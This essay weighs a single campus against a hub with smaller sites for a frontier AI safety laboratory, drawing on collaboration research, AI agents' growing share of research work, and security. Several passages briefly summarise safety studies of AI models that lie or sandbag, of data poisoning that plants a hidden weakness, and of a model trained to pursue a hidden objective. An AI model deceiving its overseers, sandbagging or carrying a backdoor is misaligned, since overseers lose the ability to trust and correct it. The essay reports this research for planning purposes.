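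*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) divided the work between two organisations. OpenAI, in San Francisco, trained two of its models to avoid covert actions such as lying or sandbagging. Apollo Research, which is mainly in London, tested whether the training worked in situations it had not covered. The rate of covert actions in one model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Each side had a whole piece of the project, as the Motorola engineers recommended, and OpenAI's claim that its training worked is more convincing because outsiders ran the tests.

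*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between Anthropic and two London institutions, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers found that about 250 planted documents could give a small model a hidden weakness, and that the same number was enough for a model over twenty times larger.

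None of these papers can show how much distance hindered the team. They also come only from projects that were finished and published, so a partnership between London and San Francisco that ended over a misunderstanding would not appear in a count of author lists.

### Where safety researchers work

Most of the field works around San Francisco Bay or in London, with smaller groups in places such as Montreal, Oxford, Boston and Zurich. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has its main office in London. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit there and to be near AI companies. Apollo Research, which is based in London, has also expanded to San Francisco. METR, in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do on their own. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its makers.

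All four organisations gather most of their staff at one main site, and the two that opened a second did so to get closer to AI companies and their employees. These choices may reflect recruitment more than productivity. Redwood could hardly split its small staff over several cities even if distance did no harm, and in both regions a researcher can change employers without moving. The MATS programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, also brings them together, in Berkeley for about three months, and some continue in London. That fits the evidence that newcomers gain most from having colleagues nearby, although as far as is known the programme has never tested this by randomly assigning some of them to stay at home.

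### Work that has to stay in one place

Security ties some tasks to particular sites, even when people work well remotely. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal. Researchers don't have to sit beside the cluster, but they need a machine that is allowed to connect to it, and every extra site with such machines gives a thief another way in.

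Restrictions on where model weights can be handled affect interpretability most, because it requires the weights, whereas ordinary evaluations only require sending the model questions. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to settle how much access matters, but a small site that cannot handle weights would clearly be unable to do some interpretability work.

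Red-teaming that involves secret knowledge is limited in a similar way. Specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration had to work within the government's classified systems to test what Anthropic's model, Claude, knows about nuclear weapons. They later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use outside those systems, and Anthropic built a filter from the list to detect dangerous conversations. An international laboratory could divide other sensitive projects between secure and ordinary sites in the same way, if someone with clearance can write down the useful part without revealing the rest.

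Sharing an office doesn't remove these barriers. METR's 2026 investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic relied on deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the work down, as Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two safety researchers could sit at neighbouring desks and still be unable to discuss a finding that only one of them is allowed to see. Clearance rules could easily create this problem on a single campus if the laboratory has staff from many countries.

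Companies sometimes grant sensitive access to people elsewhere. For the anti-scheming study, Apollo's researchers could read the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides. However, the trend may be towards bringing outside evaluators into the companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. UA.News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American law to require such evaluators. If that happens, part of the testing will move to the companies' offices, whatever a safety laboratory decides about its sites.

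### How much of the work have AI agents taken over?

All the evidence on distance comes from teams of people, but AI agents now do a large share of the work in the leading companies. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or show how much of the code people had to correct. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the volume of code is not a good guide to productivity.

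Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. AI took part in over 90% of the research, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Google DeepMind's figures look very different, mostly because the two companies count different things. People still had to edit about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes in September, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI writes over 75% of its production code, but an agent does the whole job for only 11.9% of changes. If an agent writes a hundred lines and a researcher fixes two of them, the change adds to both the AI-written share and the share needing a human.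 *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on its latest flagship model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

OpenAI has measured which research tasks its agents complete without help. The figures in the table come from its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, and from a Russian account of that report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

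| Task given to an agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering a technical question | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building an environment for training or evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Writing code to run and serve models is highly technical, yet it comes last in the table, so the table doesn't divide neatly into technical work that agents can do and conceptual work that they can't. Building environments is a large part of designing an evaluation, so agents seem to be weak at a task that matters especially to safety teams. The rates also depend on which tasks people give to agents, and a researcher who gives an agent only the hardest environments to build will make it look worse.

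In October, OpenAI's overall success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours was 46%, double the March figure, but someone still has to find out which tasks failed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical reading of the same companies' data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI.

### Do agents make nearby colleagues more or less valuable?

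If agents take over the divisible work, researchers will spend more of their week on the work that distance harms most. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers roughly 400,000 coding sessions, in which people still made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI researchers who worked on the safety of its latest models credited people with all the core ideas. A lab where agents run the experiments and five people debate which ones are worth running would have more reason to put those five in one room.

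Agents may also make it easier to keep teams in one place. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's filing attributes part of the company's growth to employees who use several agents for work that would once have needed a larger team. A ten-person team has 45 pairs of colleagues who might need to talk, and a three-person team has three. A laboratory can seat three people together in almost any city where it has an office, so it would have less need to split teams, although it might end up with more small teams that have to stay in touch. Anthropic as a whole has still grown, from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026.

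Someone also has to check what the agents produce. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers using AI wrote 30% more code, while the average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5. They found no significant increase in finished software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewing is where sitting together helped at the online retailer, so proximity could become more useful as reviewers get busier. But the benefit there was mostly that newer engineers learned from the comments, and nobody learns much from comments that go straight back to an agent.

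The argument that agents leave people with the idea stage also depends on laboratories being short of ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check AI output. A team with more ideas than it can test loses little if distance slightly reduces how many it has.

Agents could instead supply what colleagues used to, which would make proximity less valuable. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one technical specialist. Compared with people working alone without AI, the quality of solutions was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI, 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39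 for pairs with AI. So, on average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to someone with AI improved quality very little. An earlier experiment with 122 teams, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), reached a similar conclusion.

AI also helped the commercial and technical specialists at Procter & Gamble propose more balanced solutions, where those without it had tended to stay within their own field. If an agent can supply enough chemistry, a team that would have added a chemist in a second city to get a mix of disciplines can avoid the distance. However, the experiment did not compare pairs in one room with pairs on a call, and its tasks took a day, so it is weak evidence about a team that spends a year on an open question. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce solutions in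 the top tenth, which is closer to what a research laboratory wants than a good average.

Agents have changed whom people ask for help. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees were asking Claude first when they had questions they once took to colleagues, and one sent it 80% to 90% of those questions. About half said they worked with their teams as much as before. The respondents weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to answer. Models were much weaker then, so the shift has probably gone further since.

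On a distributed team, an engineer whose reviewer is eight time zones away can get an answer from an agent in a minute, without feeling guilty about asking a fourth question. Agents could therefore bring back some of the follow-up questions that the retailer's engineers stopped asking. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff came by less often but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

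Other employees were less sure, because they had learned how a system works by struggling with it, and an agent that goes straight to the answer removes that struggle. They also said that Claude started each task without the background they carried in their heads about their team's code. A newcomer can't get this tacit knowledge from an agent that lacks it, though better models may pick up more of it. In an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

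For now, agents are probably better at replacing a distant colleague who answers routine questions than a nearby one who notices that a project is heading the wrong way. An experienced researcher at a small site should gain the most, since they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The effect on a newcomer there is much harder to predict.

Safety research has a further reason for caution, because researchers are often studying the agent itself. A researcher who suspects that a model is sandbagging can't safely rely on it, or on a closely related model, to design the test, so they need someone else to ask.

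## Should a frontier safety laboratory have one campus or a hub with smaller sites?

A laboratory can't choose a separate site for each task, because the same person may design an evaluation on Monday and analyse its results on Thursday. A single campus is easier to secure and better for newcomers, while a hub with smaller sites lets the laboratory hire researchers who would not move to the campus. The better design depends mostly on how many such researchers there are and whether the laboratory splits teams between sites.

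### What the proposals recommend

Proposals for an international AI laboratory often use the name of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of its form or purpose.

Most authors who discuss location want one main centre for people. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, list physical concentration among six reasons for CERN's success, because it creates a critical mass of talent, money and equipment. They also credit visiting scientists, who take what they learn back to their home institutions. Both help to lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. CAIRNE wanted a hub for up to 800 researchers in addition to a network across Europe,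 according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*.

CERN's physicists had reason to gather at its accelerators. Chatham House notes that member states pooled money and expertise to build them. Training a frontier model has also meant concentrating huge numbers of chips in one place, which AMC Insights (2026) gives as the reason countries found computing power so hard to pool. But AI researchers don't need to be near the chips, because they can use a data centre from another country. Juijn and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would put the people in one city and the chips on one to five campuses elsewhere, much as American companies employ researchers in California and run data centres in Arizona.

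Proponents of a single talent hub argue that AI researchers are scarce and that a laboratory which can't attract enough of them will fail. They concede that several sites would bring more diversity of opinion, wider access and more experimentation, but point to Silicon Valley, where companies benefit from having many skilled people nearby. Researchers are scarce, but that could equally be a reason to open offices where they live. Silicon Valley also has hundreds of employers, so an engineer who moves there can change jobs without moving again. A lone campus in a city with little other AI work would not offer that.

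The think tank's follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible and proposes two kinds of programme. Teams that handle sensitive work, or that need to build up knowledge together over years, would work at a central facility. Other programmes would be spread across partner institutions, each with a director to coordinate it. Several member countries could then host some of the research without bargaining over the location of the central facility. To coordinate the programmes with one another, the laboratory would employ "systems engineers" who follow all of them. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7% to 9% of its research budget on such staff in 2017. That figure covers more than coordination between sites, but it suggests that coordination could cost a distributed laboratory several per cent of its budget.

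In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues proposed an institute at an American university, perhaps with satellite centres. They argue that it must have a physical centre because people need spontaneous meetings to form working relationships outside their existing networks, and they would add short visits for researchers whose employers won't release them for long. The evidence on proximity from Paris and Harvard supports their case for a physical centre. They also cite a finding that papers with authors from four or more countries are the most likely to be highly cited. This is weaker support for international teams, because citations and disruption moved in opposite directions in Lin and colleagues' data.

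Other proposals focus on security. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single body that would be among the most secure facilities on Earth. It acknowledges that centralising safety research could slow it down, and considers a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, with some loss of security and control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that safety and security may be easier to ensure in one international institution than across many developers. But one institution can have several sites. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants a single project that is "possibly physically decentralized".

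Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that people skilled in safety and security are spread across many organisations and countries, so each currently helps only one project.

A few people reject a central site altogether. Science|Business covered a plan for EDIRAS, a European AI institute that would be spread across the continent. Grobert, who supports the plan, said it would bring every part of Europe on board and that a single location would be outdated in the era of home working. A Commission official suggested Elixir, a network that shares biological data, as a model. But data is codified knowledge, which is easy to share at a distance, so Elixir's success is weak evidence about whether a distributed team can work out a research question together.

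### The case for a single campus

A new laboratory would start with staff who don't know each other, many of them new to the field, and with material it must keep secret. A single campus helps with all three problems. Scientists in onsite teams help conceive the research more often, even after statistical controls. Junior people also lost the most from the office closures at the online retailer and from the dismissals at German universities.

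The benefit of training can also grow over time, because someone who learns to judge odd test results in their first year can teach two newcomers in their fourth. A laboratory that opened many sites at once would spread its few experienced people thinly when it needed them most, and its staff would lack the shared history that seems to have protected Microsoft's distributed teams.

Security is another reason to prefer a single campus. Juijn and colleagues divide their laboratory's work into an open tier and a protected tier, which should withstand at least organised criminals and disloyal insiders, and ideally most routine operations by the leading state hackers. The protected tier requires restricted storage for model weights, guards, inspections and rules about who may see what. A second site that handled protected work would need all of these too, possibly under another country's laws.

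Secrecy can also reduce the benefit of a single campus. Brundage suggests dividing a project's technical secrets among groups so that one leaker can't reveal everything, but groups that may not discuss their work gain little from being close together. A large staff can reduce the benefit too. Juijn and colleagues budget for 3,000 staff, who would probably fill several buildings. At the retailer, a ten-minute walk was enough to lose the extra feedback, so a single campus helps a team only if its members sit together.

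### The case for smaller sites

The best argument for smaller sites is that some excellent people won't or can't move. They may have a partner with a career, children at school, elderly parents or a passport that makes visas difficult. Hiring for a single campus also depends on one country's immigration policy, and a change of government could shut out many candidates.

Smaller sites can also put researchers near the companies whose models they study. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would get access to models through agreements with leading developers. Staff in San Francisco could work inside those companies' offices more easily than staff in Geneva could. This is partly why the UK AI Security Institute opened an office in San Francisco.

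Several sites may also preserve a wider range of ideas, since long-standing neighbours in Paris came to cite more similar literature. That similarity helps people work together, but researchers don't yet know how to make advanced AI safe, so it might be better for some of them to disagree for longer.

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them, living in 27 countries, completed the survey. The most popular destination was the United States, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and France. This ranking doesn't show how many people a laboratory would lose by having a single campus, because it doesn't measure how many would refuse to move there. Most respondents already lived in the United States or Western Europe, and people who have thought about emigrating may be more likely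 to answer a survey about it.

The two most popular countries also caused the most worry. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 69% of migrant AI researchers were concerned about visa and immigration policy in the United States and 44% about policy in the United Kingdom. These answers are more than five years old and policies have changed since, but they suggest that Canada or Switzerland might be a better place for a single campus than the United States or the United Kingdom.

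Evidence on where researchers come from gives a rough idea of the pool who might move home. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope that a well-funded project could "call home" some of them. The count includes people who left decades ago and have no wish to return, so the real pool is smaller. A French researcher in California who would return to Paris might not move to London, in which case only a laboratory with a Paris site could recruit them.

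Some scientists are willing to move overseas. *Scientific Talent in America*, from the Association of American Universities, reports that a scheme at Aix-Marseille University in France drew 300 applications from the United States for 15 funded places. But applying is much easier than moving, and the scheme was for scientists in general. An AI researcher with offers from several companies would give up far more salary by moving.

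### Do researchers do better in a larger cluster?

A campus in a city full of AI researchers might also make its staff more productive. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) tested this idea on 109,846 American inventors. The study defines a cluster as all the inventors in one field in one city, and the ten largest computer science clusters contain 69% of the country's inventors in that field.

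Moretti estimated that the elasticity of patenting with respect to cluster size is 0.0676, so a cluster 10% larger is associated with about 0.7% more patents per inventor. Doubling the cluster would add 4.8%, and a cluster ten times as large would add 17%. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* cites this result as showing that large clusters make inventors more productive, as opposed to attracting productive ones.

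Moretti's conclusion that large clusters make inventors more productive now looks doubtful. Wiebe (2026) re-analysed the data in a comment accepted by the *American Economic Review*, which published the original study. Moretti had followed inventors who moved between cities. If large clusters help, inventors should patent more after moving to a larger cluster and less after moving to a smaller one. Wiebe found that the original test did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving, and that a test using it showed no effect.

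Moretti's other check was meant to rule out causes such as a local subsidy that attracts inventors and also raises their output. It used changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but a sorting error made the code subtract one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city in two years. With the error fixed, the estimate was not statistically significant. The original correlation remains, at 0.0588 in Wiebe's version of the sample, but it may not be causal. The corrected tests also don't rule out a benefit from clusters, since Wiebe notes that errors in the recorded moves could hide a real effect.

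Larger clusters may also produce weaker patents. In Wiebe's main estimates, doubling a cluster goes with about 5% fewer citations per patent, which would cancel the gain in the number of patents. However, Wiebe divides each patent's citations among its inventors, and teams are larger in larger clusters, so some of the fall may reflect team size. In one version of the analysis, dividing the credit differently shrinks the elasticity from −0.061 to −0.023, which is not significant at the 5% level. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises readers not to change their minds much because of the original paper.

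Even if Moretti's estimate is right, it matters more for the choice of cities than for the number of sites. Suppose a city has 2,000 AI researchers and a laboratory brings 200 more. If the laboratory sent 80 of them elsewhere, the cluster would have 2,120 people instead of 2,200, and output per person there would be about 0.25% lower. The other 80 would produce about 14% less if they went to a city with a cluster a tenth of the size. So a laboratory would lose little by opening sites in Zurich or San Francisco, but it might lose a lot by opening one in each funder's capital.

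### How much must wider recruitment add?

A simple model can show how much better a hub-and-spoke laboratory's recruitment must be to make up for distance. Let *s* be the share of projects that span sites and *d* the fraction of output that each of them loses. If wider recruitment raises output by a fraction *g*, the laboratory produces (1 + *g*)(1 − *s* × *d*) times as much as a single campus. The two designs are equal when

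g = 1 / (1 − s × d) − 1

The citation studies supply values for *d*. The raw gap in disruptive papers, 28% against 22%, is a loss of 21.4%. The gap after controls, 20.4% against 19.5%, is a loss of 4.4%. Chen and colleagues found that teams in mathematics, computer science and engineering lost 1.1 percentage points after splitting, a loss of roughly 11% on a base of about 10% for all fields. The table gives the gain in output that recruitment must supply.

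| Loss per split project | Every project split | One project in five split |
|---|---|---|
| 21.4% (raw gap) | 27% | 4.5% |
| 11% (technical fields) | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4.4% (gap after controls) | 4.6% | 0.9% |

For a laboratory of 200 equally productive researchers, a 27% gain means about 55 more, a 4.5% gain means nine, and a 0.9% gain means two. The share of projects that are split, *s*, matters as much as the size of the penalty, *d*, and managers can choose *s* but can't change *d* much. A laboratory that assumes the highest penalty estimate but splits only a fifth of its projects needs about the same gain as one that assumes the lowest and splits all of them.

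A laboratory may be able to afford 27% more staff. In Juijn and colleagues' plan, staff cost €4.5 billion out of €31.5 billion over three years, so that increase would raise the total by about 4%. However, their laboratory would train its own large models, and a safety laboratory with fewer chips would spend a larger share on people. If the number of posts is fixed, wider recruitment can help only by filling them with better researchers.

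Suppose the world has 1,000 suitable people, the laboratory wants the best 200, and 30% of them won't move to its campus. It would hire 140 of the best 200 and fill the other 60 posts with lower-ranked people, going down to about the 286th. If those 60 produce 15% less, the campus has the output of 191 top researchers. A laboratory with sites that reached everybody would have the output of 200, or 4.7% more. That gain just offsets the controlled penalty for splitting every project, but is far below the 27% needed to offset the raw penalty. If the sites reached only half of the people who won't move, the gain would be 2.4%.

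The 30% and 15% figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on both. If a few researchers each produced as much as ten ordinary ones, a laboratory of 200 that had to replace three of them with ordinary researchers would lose up to 12% of its output. That is more than it would lose by splitting every project if the controlled penalty applied, but less than if the raw penalty did.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

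- It ignores training. If newcomers at smaller sites learned so much less that the laboratory's output ended up 3% lower, the smallest figure in the table would rise from 0.9% to 4.0%.
- It ignores delay. Work that crossed sites at Lucent took much longer, and a test that finds a dangerous ability after a company has released the model is worth much less than one that finds it before.
- It treats all projects and all researchers as equally good, and it ignores the cost of running extra sites.
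- It measures output in disruptive papers. A careful evaluation can score below zero on the disruption index, so *d* may be quite wrong for much of what a safety laboratory does.

The break-even figures are probably too low because the model omits training and delay. The mildest estimates are the least reliable, since even a small error from these omissions would exceed the estimated penalty.

### Four designs compared

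Four designs cover most of what the proposals describe. The table compares them on the same criteria.

| | Single campus | Whole teams at each site | Split teams | Whole teams with regular gatherings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceiving ideas | Easy, if teams sit together | Easy within a team | Harder | Easy within a team, sometimes possible across teams |
| Training newcomers | Best | Good where a site has senior staff | Worst | Good where a site has senior staff |
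| Contact between teams | Best | Weakest | Fairly good | Partly restored |
| Security | One site to protect | Sensitive teams can share one site | Sensitive projects may need several secure sites | Sensitive teams can share one site |
| Recruitment | Only people who will move | Wider, but each site must fill a team | Widest | Wider, but each site must fill a team |
| Gain needed from recruitment | None | Near zero in the model | 4.6% to 27% | About 1.5%, for travel |

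The evidence for a single campus is strongest on training, where the retailer's data and the German dismissals both support it. The evidence on output is much weaker. Citation studies find a small penalty for distributed teams after controls, but they compare teams, not laboratories, so they can't show that a single campus does better than several sites when no team is split between sites.

If each site has whole teams, the closest evidence is the Motorola engineers' advice and the record of Windows Vista, which both favour clear ownership of each part of the product. The main danger is that sites lose touch with each other, as groups at Microsoft did when everyone began working from home. Lin and colleagues' finding on seniority is also a reason not to staff a small site with junior people who report to a manager elsewhere. A site with only one interpretability researcher can't form an interpretability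 team, so that person would have to change topic or join a team at another site.

The evidence from the citation studies, the retailer and Lucent bears directly on split teams, and most of it is unfavourable. The advantage of a split team is that it can include a single brilliant person in Toronto, who also keeps the two sites in contact. This is worth doing when the person is experienced and already knows the team. A laboratory that split every team to please its funders would accept the largest penalty for a benefit it could also get by placing whole teams in the same countries.

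Regular gatherings address the main weakness of placing whole teams at separate sites, and they take little time. Four trips a year with two days of travel each would take 8 of a researcher's roughly 220 working days. If 80 of the 200 researchers work at smaller sites, travel would take about 1.5% of all researchers' working time. The studies of the Harvard sessions and cheaper flights suggest that short meetings can start collaborations, though neither followed a laboratory that brought its own staff together every few months. Gatherings do little for a newcomer who needs daily help. They also require visas, so a laboratory with staff from many countries should hold them where most of its people can enter.

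For a laboratory that needs people in several countries, the best of these designs seems to be keeping each team together at one site and holding regular gatherings. The laboratory could start with one hub for the sensitive work and most newcomers, and open a smaller site only when it can hire the core of a team there at once, as OpenAI did in Zurich.
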